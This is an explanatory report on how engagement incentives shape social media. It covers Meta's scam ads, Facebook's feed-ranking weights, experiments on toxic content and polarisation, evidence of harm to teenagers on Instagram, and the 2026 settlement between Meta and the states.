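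If platforms were liable for scam losses, Meta would pay in proportion to what users lost, and it would no longer save money by leaving a scam running when victims lost more than the ads brought in. An internal analysis estimated that possible rules of this kind in Europe and Britain could cost up to $9.3 billion. But a platform that must pay for every fraud may turn away small, honest businesses, and users who expect compensation may be less careful. In March 2026 the British government proposed to shift more responsibility for stopping scams onto technology, telecoms and financial firms, but critics quoted by The Record, a cybersecurity news site, said the plan imposed no substantial obligations on those firms.

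That same month Meta (2026) made its most concrete commitment so far, promising to raise the share of its ad revenue that comes from verified advertisers from 70% to 90% before 2027. The rest would come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. No law required Meta to do this worldwide, so the promise departed from the "reactive only" stance, although it followed months of bad publicity and the first lawsuit. When The Record's reporters asked why the goal was not 100%, Meta replied that verification works best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach".

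The 10% of revenue that Meta's March goal leaves out comes to roughly $20 billion at the 2025 level, more than the $16 billion that Meta had projected from scams and banned goods in 2024. The goal will therefore do much less good if scammers can pose as small businesses such as ice cream shops. Progress is also hard to follow from outside. *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026), published by the Turkish news site Haberler on 19 November, quoted Sezen Yeşil, Meta's policy director for Türkiye and Azerbaijan, as saying that 50% of advertisers were verified. Her figure is a share of advertisers, while the March goal is a share of revenue. Because big advertisers spend far more than small ones, Meta could be close to 90% of revenue with only half its advertisers verified.

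## Feeds ranked by engagement

A social network earns money from the advertisements between posts in a feed, so it earns more by choosing posts that keep people scrolling. Critics say that this incentive favours posts that make people angry. The criticism combines two claims, that hostile posts raise engagement and that they do harm, and each needs separate evidence.

### How a post gets its place

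A feed algorithm selects candidates from a large pool of posts, scores them and sorts them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes this process at a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. When someone opens the app, the software narrows billions of videos to several million, scores each of these for that user, and sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the user's phone.

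The score is built from predictions. For each post, the software estimates the probability that this user will take each of several actions, based on past behaviour. Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They included retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The software multiplies each probability p by a weight w and adds up the results:

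score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The probabilities come from data, but people at the company choose the weights, and Luo and colleagues write that business goals determine them.

Suppose either a photo of a friend's new dog or a furious argument about immigration could go at the top of a user's feed. The user is much more likely to "like" the photo but slightly more likely to comment on the argument. A like has a weight of 1.

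| | New dog | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of a comment | 1% | 2% |
| Score if a comment has a weight of 5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Score if a comment has a weight of 30 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The argument post ranks above the dog post once the weight on comments exceeds 15. The user and the predictions are the same in both cases, and the order changes only because someone at the company decided that comments are worth more.

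Companies also try to limit harm by lowering the scores of posts that look dangerous or false. This can fail when a post's original score is very high. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that the average Facebook post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Facebook's demotions could halve a score, but a post with half a billion points still appeared at the top of the feed. The penalty therefore had the least effect on the posts predicted to spread furthest.

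### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2017 Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the service. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, especially between friends and family. He presented the change as a sacrifice, saying he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used internal documents to report the less publicised motive, which was to reverse the fall in engagement.

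Facebook put the first version together in just over a month. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, described an internal note from December 2017 that explained how. Staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and combined the answers with experiments on what led people to post more. They settled on these weights for the first half of 2018:

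- 1 point for a like.
- 5 points for a reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry", or for a reshare without any added text.
- 15 points for an RSVP to an event. (Hagey and Horwitz give 30.)
- 30 points for a "significant" comment, message or reshare.

The formula then reduced the total for people who were not close, multiplying it by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment from a stranger therefore still earned 9 points. A comment counted as significant mainly because of its length, at least about five different words, so an insult could easily qualify. The survey had asked people whose feedback they valued and in what form, but the note did not mention any questions about the content of posts or comments.

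The change was good for business. In tests from August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. A 2019 research note quoted by Metz also attributed higher revenue to it. Hagey and Horwitz reported that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the 2019 note recorded an increase in time spent looking at the feed, so the two sources may have measured different things. The gain did not last long. By early 2019, the ranking team had concluded that optimising for MSI was no longer an effective way to increase "sessions", the number of times people open Facebook.

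In autumn 2018, within the first year of the new ranking, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that it rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed post about things white people are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year, so Peretti was not neutral. But a Facebook researcher then checked BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and domains, and found that links with more negative comments also got more clicks.

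In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported what European political parties had told them. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had increased the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. However, a party that runs a nasty campaign has a reason to blame Facebook. A security firm found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose 43% in 15 months, but its count began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which would have made people angrier anyway. Andy Stone, Facebook's spokesman, said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

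Facebook's data scientists thought much of the problem came from "downstream MSI", a boost for posts that were likely to draw comments or shares as they passed along a chain of reshares. Reducing the boost for civic and health information cut the spread of false content in early tests, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but she told colleagues afterwards, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content.

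### A costly fix and a free one

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes a series of experiments, called "P(Bad for the World)", in which Facebook measured how demoting objectionable posts affected use of the site. Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, and found that posts with a large audience were more likely to be called bad. Staff then trained software to predict which posts users would call bad, and demoted them. Objectionable content became less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. An internal summary reads, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

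Meta could spend at most 0.15% of revenue to remove scam ads. For the feed, it seems to have been willing to accept almost no loss of visits. Joe Osborne, another Facebook spokesman, said that the company never decides on a change to the feed solely because of its effect on time spent. How far sessions fell in the test is not public. Users may also call a post bad for the world because it reports an earthquake, so some of the lost visits may have come from hiding news that people were right to want.

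A fix can also leave user activity unchanged, as happened with the "angry" emoji. Facebook gave the emoji a weight of 5 in 2017 and 4 in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. Staff proposed lowering the weight that year, but Facebook rejected the proposal at the last minute because it was wary of treating emotions differently. In September 2020 it set the weight to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and, as Merrill and Oremus reported, their level of activity did not change.

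One reason may be that users clicked "angry" only 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, angry reactions added only about 3% to the points from likes, though they could matter a great deal for a particular post. So for three years Facebook kept a harmful weight that probably earned it very little. Caution, internal disagreement and users' inability to compare their feeds with ones ranked under different weights explain this better than the profit motive does.

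### Why behaviour is a poor guide to what people want

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, showed that a platform can fail its users even if it ignores revenue and tries only to make them happy. In their example, a party guest absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of crisps, and a kind host refills it, although the guest was hoping that someone would take it away.

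Their model gives each user inconsistent preferences by splitting the user into an impulsive self and a reflective one. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and its satisfaction is what counts as the user's welfare. A visit then has two phases:

1. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item it still wants more with probability q, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average.
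2. Once the reflective self has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it and still cost W each. But with probability p the impulsive self finds the current item appealing and goes on to the next one before the user can think about leaving. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average.

Engagement, meaning the expected length of a visit, is the sum of the two:

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The user's expected welfare is

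E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If E[S] would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. It lengthens the visit and lowers welfare. For example, let v be 1.5, W be 1 and q be 0.9:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | User's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 11 | 4 |
| 80% | 14 | 1 |
| 83.3% | 15 | 0 |
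| 90% | 0 | 0 |

A platform that moves down this table one A/B test at a time sees engagement rise at every step until users abruptly quit. Visits are longest, at 15 items, where users get no benefit. Visits could also reach 15 items because the content held the reflective self's interest for longer. If p stays at zero and q rises from 0.9 to 0.933, the average visit is again 15 items, but welfare is 7.5. The platform cannot distinguish these two cases from visit length alone.

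Moreish content isn't always bad, because it may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises by 0.4 as p goes from 0 to 1. Welfare then peaks at 6 when moreishness is 50% and visits last 11 items. Up to that point, both the user and the platform gain. Beyond it, engagement keeps rising, to nearly 19 items, while welfare falls to zero.

The model favours platforms by assuming that users correctly predict what a visit will be worth to them. Under that assumption, a platform can use up the whole benefit of a visit but can't make users worse off than if they had stayed away. People who underestimate how long they will scroll don't have this protection. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, in *Human bias in algorithm design*, cite an experiment that paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. Participants reported greater well-being and afterwards used Facebook 22% less than before, which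 suggests that part of their earlier use was habit. Morewedge and colleagues also argue that non-profit organisations and governments have the same problem, because they too learn from what people do.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) presents a model in which users can correct the algorithm themselves by refusing tempting items, but they have to refuse often. If a tempting video holds someone for 10 minutes and a worthwhile one for 4, the algorithm will favour the tempting kind until the person refuses it more than 60% of the time. Each refusal gives up some enjoyment now for a better feed later, so only people who plan far enough ahead will bother. A small extra effort that the algorithm can observe, such as clicking a button that does nothing else, makes correction much easier because people can signal disinterest without leaving.

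Users can also act together. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) studies campaigns in which people deliberately engage with posts they believe an algorithm is suppressing. These campaigns can improve recommendations for minorities whose tastes the algorithm has failed to learn. But if the platform earns money from engagement, the campaigns also raise its earnings, because participants click more than they otherwise would.

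### A reminder to go to bed

Luo and colleagues found a real case in which software learned something commercially useful from a well-meant measure. In spring 2022, a Chinese short-video platform recorded 28 celebrities giving viewers a friendly reminder that it was late and time to sleep. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, it raised these videos' scores slightly between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the control group.

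During the campaign week, the treated group used the app 14.75% more at night and 2.18% more overall. Only 18% of them had received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. Eight weeks later, their night-time use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to a gap in the software's data. It had rarely shown celebrity videos to some people who would have liked them, so it had little evidence of their taste. The reminders supplied that evidence, and the software began to recommend more entertainment. The share of gaming videos in the treated users' feeds rose by nearly 4%, while the shares of news and books fell. The reminders may also have worked partly as advertising for celebrities, since people became more likely to watch what the software recommended, but advertising alone would not so easily explain why the mix of recommended videos changed for weeks.

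Time in the app, the platform's main business metric, went up, but the study did not measure sleep or satisfaction. Luo and colleagues describe the outcome as a better match between users and videos. That may have been true in the moment, but someone who wanted to be asleep by 1 a.m. would probably disagree.

### Whether hostile posts pay

The most direct evidence on commercial incentives comes from an experiment that needed no cooperation from the platforms. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic text from a randomly chosen group without notice. A post or comment counted as toxic if software predicted that at least three in ten people would find it rude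 or disrespectful enough to put them off a discussion. Over six weeks, the extension hid 7% of what the group would otherwise have seen.

People in that group spent 9.2% less time on Facebook, or 1.3 minutes a day. They saw 27% fewer ads there and 6% fewer on Twitter. At the price the researchers used, $6.72 per thousand ads, Facebook loses about $5.60 a year in revenue from each such user. To make up for it, Facebook would have to charge 37% more per ad. There is little evidence on whether advertisers would pay that much for a more civil setting. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, many advertisers worried about appearing next to offensive posts, and the average ad price there fell from $1.75 to $0.68, but in 2024 it was $2.23.

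The group shifted part of the lost time to rivals, spending 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. A platform that reduces toxic content when its competitors don't may therefore be at a disadvantage. The users' own posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, which benefits other people but brings the platform no revenue.

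The study covers desktop browsers only, and most participants came through ads on Twitter, so the exact percentages may not apply to people who scroll on their phones. But a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people had a similar result. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, though they earned nothing by doing so. The researchers also asked how much money people would want to read similar posts again. People seemed to want more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, which suggests that they disliked it. The amounts did not clearly differ for a post that was only profane, and people found it more entertaining than the clean version.

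Results have differed on other platforms. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. One of them, in 2023 and 2024, scored posts and comments as people wrote them and filtered the offensive ones from the feed. The trials measured participation, visits and how much offensive content people wrote, and filtering changed none of these. Nextdoor could apparently have filtered its feed without reducing activity, as Facebook could when it stopped counting angry reactions.

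*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested algorithms that could reorder, remove or add posts on Facebook, X (formerly Twitter) and Reddit. It reports less polarisation with no loss of engagement. In the summer of 2024, 17,095 people installed its browser extension, but only 9,386 kept it for a week and 5,294 still had it the following January. If the new rankings drove some of them away, measuring engagement among those who stayed would understate the loss. Even so, the result suggests that whether reducing polarisation lowers engagement depends on the method. Hiding posts leaves people with less to read, but a better ranking can replace those posts with others.

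### Whether the feed harms the people who read it

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's algorithm in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm chose and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from. The difference between the lists therefore shows what the algorithm added to users' own choices about whom to follow.

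The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets vary; by convention 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Compared with tweets in the chronological list, the algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47, and 0.75 among political tweets) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17). Users liked the algorithm's choices very slightly better overall (0.06), but liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). In Twitter's own A/B tests, people had spent more time with the algorithmic feed, so in politics, at least, it was holding their attention with tweets they said they liked less.

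Letting people choose isn't a complete remedy. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted to see, anger and partisanship fell, mostly because tweets from the other side disappeared. Hostility towards the reader's own side dropped, but hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Using that hostility to break ties between equally wanted tweets reduced it without making the feed more one-sided. (The re-ranking had only about 20 tweets per person to work with, half of which Twitter's algorithm had already picked.)

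A bad feeling right after reading a tweet may not last. During the 2020 American election campaign, academics working with Meta moved some consenting users of Facebook and Instagram to a chronological feed. They hypothesised that this would reduce polarisation, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. People used the platforms less. Luo and colleagues, who group this experiment with one that deactivated accounts, estimate that such drastic changes reduced use by 20 to 50%. But over three months the researchers found no significant effect on polarisation. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* adds that political knowledge and offline activity, such as signing petitions or attending rallies, did not change either.

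This is strong evidence that ranking by engagement is profitable, and fairly strong evidence against the idea that the ranked feed quickly makes its readers more partisan. It provides less evidence about whether a better ranking would help. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* argues that a chronological feed was never a realistic alternative, because Facebook has so many posts that it works well only with some kind of ranking. Facebook also changed the ranked feed during the experiment. Roose and colleagues reported that, a few days after the election, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to the quality of news publishers, which made hyperpartisan pages less visible. For those weeks, the researchers were comparing the chronological feed with this modified feed rather than the usual one.

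The experiment also changed the feeds of individual users while everyone else's stayed the same. If a ranking algorithm leads a Polish party to make 80% of its posts negative, those posts also reach people with chronological feeds, so comparing the two groups won't reveal this effect. Detecting it would require changing the ranking for a whole country and comparing its politics with another's. Facebook introduced its 2018 change almost everywhere at once, which left few unaffected publishers or parties for comparison.

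## Instagram, teenagers and the cost of liability

The researchers who altered people's feeds mostly studied adults, but the largest legal claims against Meta concern teenagers, especially on Instagram. The lawsuits revealed internal documents in which Meta estimated the cost of several safer versions of the app. The plaintiffs say Meta rejected some of these versions in 2019 and 2020. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay for the alleged harm without admitting wrongdoing.

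Teenagers don't pay to use Instagram, but Meta has good reason to want them as users. Staff described new teenage users as "mission critical to the success of Instagram" in documents from 2024, according to Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group that summarised an unsealed court filing.

### What safer settings would have cost

In 2019 Meta considered making all teenagers' accounts private by default, so that only followers they had approved could see their posts. *Senators ask Meta why it waited so long*, from Senator Schatz's office, cites a court document alleging that Meta decided against the change after finding that it would "likely smash engagement". By 2020, according to the Tech Oversight Project, Meta's growth team had forecast a loss of 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year. Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) notes that in 2021 the company announced private accounts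 as the default for new American users under 16. Meta began putting all teenagers on Instagram into private accounts in September 2024. The delay was therefore about two years for the first group and five for other teenagers.

Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* describes Project Daisy, a January 2020 experiment in which Meta hid like counts. Earlier research had suggested that getting fewer likes was associated with worse mental health for some teenagers, particularly girls. The states alleged that Meta expected hiding likes to reduce its advertising revenue by 1%, and then declined to make it the default. One per cent of Meta's 2025 advertising revenue is about $2 billion, but the estimate may have covered users of all ages, in which case hiding likes only for teenagers would have cost less. Meta has long maintained that the experiment's results were inconclusive.

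Meta did launch other safety features, but left it to teenagers to find them and turn them on. Take a Break, from 2021, reminded people to stop scrolling, and Quiet Mode, from 2023, silenced notifications late at night. In December 2021, the day before Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified to Congress, Meta published a blog post under his name. It announced that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* reported what the post left out. According to internal documents shown at a trial in 2026, only 1.8% of users adopted Take a Break, and 8.7% adopted Quiet Mode. Ninety per cent of 1.8% is about 16 users in every 1,000. (Platformer reported an even lower figure for break reminders, 0.165%, from a former employee's testimony. The two numbers may come from different dates or groups of users.)

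Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that Take a Break was "designed to fail". He compared it to an airbag that drivers would have to switch on every time they got into the car (Fortune, 2026). George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on Instagram's safety features in 2022 and 2023, testified that the leadership refused to turn on Quiet Mode by default for younger teenagers, and that such defaults would have had a "notable negative impact" on engagement. When he raised the low adoption figures, his manager told him not to worry, because the team existed partly to protect Meta against coming lawsuits.

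Mosseri answered that Take a Break was one feature among many and that its use had since "significantly improved". Meta turned both features on by default in 2024, when it introduced Teen Accounts, although a teenager can still swipe away a break reminder. *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'* (Bell, 2026) reports his response to evidence that employees had limited how much data on teen safety he saw. If they did, he would have found it harder to weigh the harm against the loss of engagement.

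Meta describes these years differently. It says that plaintiffs' lawyers quoted selectively, and it lists protections going back to 2017, including suicide prevention tools and a 2021 rule that stopped adults from starting private chats with teenagers they weren't connected to. It also says that it knowingly accepted measures that could hurt growth. This claim has some support, since by Meta's count teenagers in the new accounts spent less time on Instagram overnight. Even so, Meta may have accepted that risk to growth in 2024 after avoiding it for five years.

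### How strong the evidence of harm is

Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave internal documents to the press and Congress in 2021. The best-known finding, as Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* summarises it, was that Instagram worsened body image issues for one in three teenage girls. The finding rests on girls' own reports, and the survey had no comparison group without Instagram. The girls may well have been right, but people aren't always good at identifying what made them feel worse.

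In a 2020 experiment called Project Mercury, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen asked selected users to deactivate Facebook for a week. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reported that those who stopped felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with other people. Meta ended the project without publishing the results. According to TechSpot, the company doubted the results because negative press about social media might have influenced participants.

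That objection is reasonable, because people know when they have quit Facebook and may report feeling better if they expect to. But the usual response to a doubtful result is a better study, and few organisations were better placed to run one. The experiment was also about Facebook, so it is only indirect evidence about teenagers on Instagram.

In its defence, Meta cites a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which it reads as showing that social media has no population-level impact on adolescent mental health. The report's committee concluded, more cautiously, that the research it reviewed did not support the claim that there is such an impact. Meta also points to a federal survey in which the share of 12- to 17-year-olds who had major depressive episodes fell from 21% in 2021 to 15% in 2024, while social media use held steady or rose. This is evidence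 against the idea that more use always means more depression, but it can't rule out harm, because 2021 was a pandemic year and a lot else changed afterwards, including Instagram's settings.

Braghieri and colleagues (2022) linked social media to depression among college students. In 2023 the US Surgeon General warned that social media might harm children and adolescents, and called for more research.

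Part of the disagreement is about what to measure, because an average can hide serious harm to a minority. If an app made 5% of teenagers worse off by half a standard deviation and the other 95% better off by less than three hundredths of one, the average would not change. A doctor treating the 5% and a statistician studying the whole population could reach different conclusions and both be right. On balance, there is fairly good evidence that Instagram harms some teenagers, but much weaker evidence that it harms the average teenager.

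Experiments in which only a few people quit the app also can't show how those people would feel if their friends had quit too. The participants escape whatever the app was doing to them, but they may be left out because everyone else is still using it.

### Staying because everyone else does

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tried to measure that missing quantity in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). Economists usually value a product by asking how much people would need to be paid to give it up. That method assumes that other people will keep using the product and that it doesn't affect those who don't use it.

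In a simple example, two friends are deciding whether to use an app. If neither uses it, each gets 0. If only one does, that person gets 5 and the friend left out gets −40. If both use it, each gets −10. Joining is better for each friend whatever the other does, since 5 beats 0 and −10 beats −40. So both join and end up worse off than if the app did not exist. The usual method would record a benefit of 30 for each friend, the difference between −10 and −40. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, and it can arise even if nobody is impulsive or mistaken.

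To look for such traps, they recruited American college students in the summer of 2023 and took the active users of each app through three steps:

1. How much would you need to be paid to deactivate your account for four weeks while everyone else stays on?
2. How much would you need if all participating students at your university were also paid to deactivate?
3. Would you rather have all the participating students, including yourself, deactivated or not, and how much money would you give up to get your way?

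The researchers told students, truthfully, that they would carry out the mass deactivation at any university where two-thirds of students signed up. The offers could have real consequences, which gave students a reason to answer honestly. As a comparison, the researchers also asked about map apps such as Google Maps. Bursztyn and colleagues report these averages:

| | TikTok | Instagram | Map apps |
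|---|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 | $49 |
| Payment needed to leave along with others | $39 | $37 | $41 |
| Value of the app when everyone stays or goes together | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |
| Number of users | 371 | 235 | 272 |

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit TikTok on their own, but would have paid $24 to have everyone quit together. When students who did not use TikTok were included, the average amount they would have paid for everyone to quit was $43. Students who used something they wished would disappear most often said they did so for fear of missing out.

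The result for Instagram is much weaker. The average among 235 people was −$6, but their answers varied so much that the standard error is about $7, so the true value could easily be zero or slightly positive. The median Instagram user's answer was +$10. Another reason for caution is that the value of map apps fell by $32 between the first question and the third, although few people would feel left out because their friends use map apps. Some of the fall may therefore come from how people respond to a question about everybody. Instagram's value fell by $53, which leaves about $21 specific to Instagram.

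The participants were also about 21 on average, and fewer than half of the Instagram users the researchers approached were willing to take part. Those most attached to the app may have refused, but in the 2023 draft of the paper, Bursztyn and colleagues reported that 39% of the people who refused would also have preferred a world without Instagram. Students who thought the mass deactivation was likely to happen valued Instagram at −$19, compared with $4 for the rest, so disbelief probably made the average valuation too high. It is unknown whether younger teenagers feel the same way, though it would be surprising if they minded being left out less than college students do.

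Market discipline fails in this kind of trap even when users see the harm clearly. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, people quit once a visit is worth less to them than staying away. Here the app's popularity has made staying away worse, so people will put up with a worse app. A student who would pay $24 to be rid of TikTok looks like a loyal user in TikTok's own data. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can also exploit this effect, increasing demand by making life less pleasant for people without an account, for example with features that divide them more sharply from account holders.

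A law can solve the problem by making users leave together. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect in December 2025, and by August 2026 at least ten countries had passed or implemented similar bans, according to Platformer. But a ban also takes the app away from people who enjoy it, and the experiment suggests that as many people may enjoy Instagram as want it gone.

### Five years from disclosure to settlement

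After the 2021 disclosures, a bipartisan group of state attorneys general began investigating Meta. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) dates the resulting federal complaint to 24 October 2023. In it, twenty-nine states accused Meta of designing features that addict children, hiding the risks, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Nine other attorneys general sued in their own states' courts.

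The claim about under-13s was probably the strongest. Federal law requires a parent's permission to collect their personal data, and the complaint cited an internal report, presented to Mark Zuckerberg, of four million Instagram users under that age. Béjar testified that Meta had "no goals, no metrics" for finding them, although it had sophisticated systems for detecting fake accounts.

Meta tried to end the federal case before trial, but the California Attorney General announced in June 2026 that the judge had refused (*Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win*, 2026). In August an appeals court dismissed an appeal that relied on Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for users' posts (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order*, 2026). By then, judges and juries had begun to accept that this protection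 does not cover a platform's design. The plaintiffs could therefore sue over endless scrolling, notifications and like counts without blaming Meta for any particular post.

Juries reached the first verdicts in March 2026. On March 24, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay a $375 million penalty in a youth safety case. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found against the company in a suit by a 20-year-old woman identified in court as K.G.M. The $6 million award was small for a company of Meta's size, but thousands of similar suits were pending.

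New Mexico's case then went to a second stage without a jury. On 6 August the judge ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, ordered changes to the service in the state, and awarded about $567 million to repair the damage. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Meta asked the court on 8 September to vacate both judgments, and that the court stayed the judgment.

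The federal trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August, with the states seeking about $200 billion. Meta had warned in a filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure that legal experts thought unlikely or impossible. Eight days in, before Zuckerberg had testified, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and US territories. It reached a separate deal with Texas for about $1 billion. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported that the judge approved the federal settlement the same day.

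For American users under 18, Meta agreed to:

- limit use of Instagram and Facebook to two hours a day in total, unless a parent lifts the limit
- block most of both apps from midnight to 6 a.m.
- mute most notifications from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days
- hide like counts by default, as Project Daisy had done
- prohibit filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- improve its age checks and submit them to outside audits.

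Teenagers can still send direct messages at any time, so the limits restrict the feed more than contact with friends. That seems sensible if teenagers stay on the app for fear of missing out. The app also closes from midnight to six for every American teenager, so none of them is left out during those hours, which no teenager could have achieved by quitting alone.

The settlement leaves the recommendation algorithm on. According to EPIC, a privacy group, teenagers can choose a chronological feed and turn off autoplay, and parents can require either. Teenagers or their parents have to find these options, as they did with Take a Break. *You only get like two hours of alcohol* (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026) quotes Béjar's objections that two hours of a harmful product are still harmful and that the agreement lets Meta define harm. He was more positive about the age checks because they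 come with targets and independent testing.

### What the settlement costs

Meta's quarterly report puts the total at up to $18.59 billion. About $12.7 billion of that goes to the states unconditionally, in yearly instalments over ten years. Another $5.3 billion depends on Meta's rivals, and the remainder covers privacy claims and the states' legal costs.

The unconditional part comes to $1.27 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. It is 2.1% of Meta's 2025 net income, which MacRumors' *Meta Agrees to Limit Teens' Time on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports as $60.5 billion. The ten payments were worth $7.8 billion on the day of the settlement, assuming a 10% discount rate and a first payment one year later.

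Under the deterrence formula, the delay was profitable if weaker protection for teenagers earned Meta more than about $1 billion a year in extra profit from August 2020 to August 2026. With interest at 10%, that amount adds up to $7.8 billion, which equals the unconditional payments. The break-even point assumes Meta knew in 2020 that it would have to make these payments. It did not know, so the expected penalty was even smaller.

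Nobody outside Meta knows whether the true figure was above $1 billion. The alleged estimate for hidden likes, 1% of advertising revenue, suggests that it could have been, since hiding likes is only one feature. But Meta's revenue was much smaller in 2020, and the estimate may include adults. The calculation also leaves out legal fees, the other lawsuits and the new limits. If teenagers spend much less time on the apps, the limits may cost Meta more than the one-time payments, because they would reduce its revenue every day they applied.

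### Why $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok

Meta will release the remaining $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and also pay a matching sum. Reports differ on the matching sum. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, wrote that the two companies would split it between them, while MacRumors reported $5.3 billion each. Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* also includes Snap, the owner of Snapchat, among the rivals that must accept equivalent terms.

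If the rivals agree, Meta will also tighten its own rules, with a one-hour limit on each app and a night-time block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. If they don't, the two-hour limit and the block on night-time notifications will last five years instead of ten.

Meta explained the arrangement in an open letter to the two companies. When teenagers face restrictions on one app, it wrote, "they simply move to another" (Axios' *Meta agrees to $17 billion deal* (2026)). The claim is self-serving, but there is evidence for it. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts on three platforms, people spent part of the time they saved on competing sites. If only one company protects teenagers, it may lose them to a competitor, which would reduce its revenue without making them safer.

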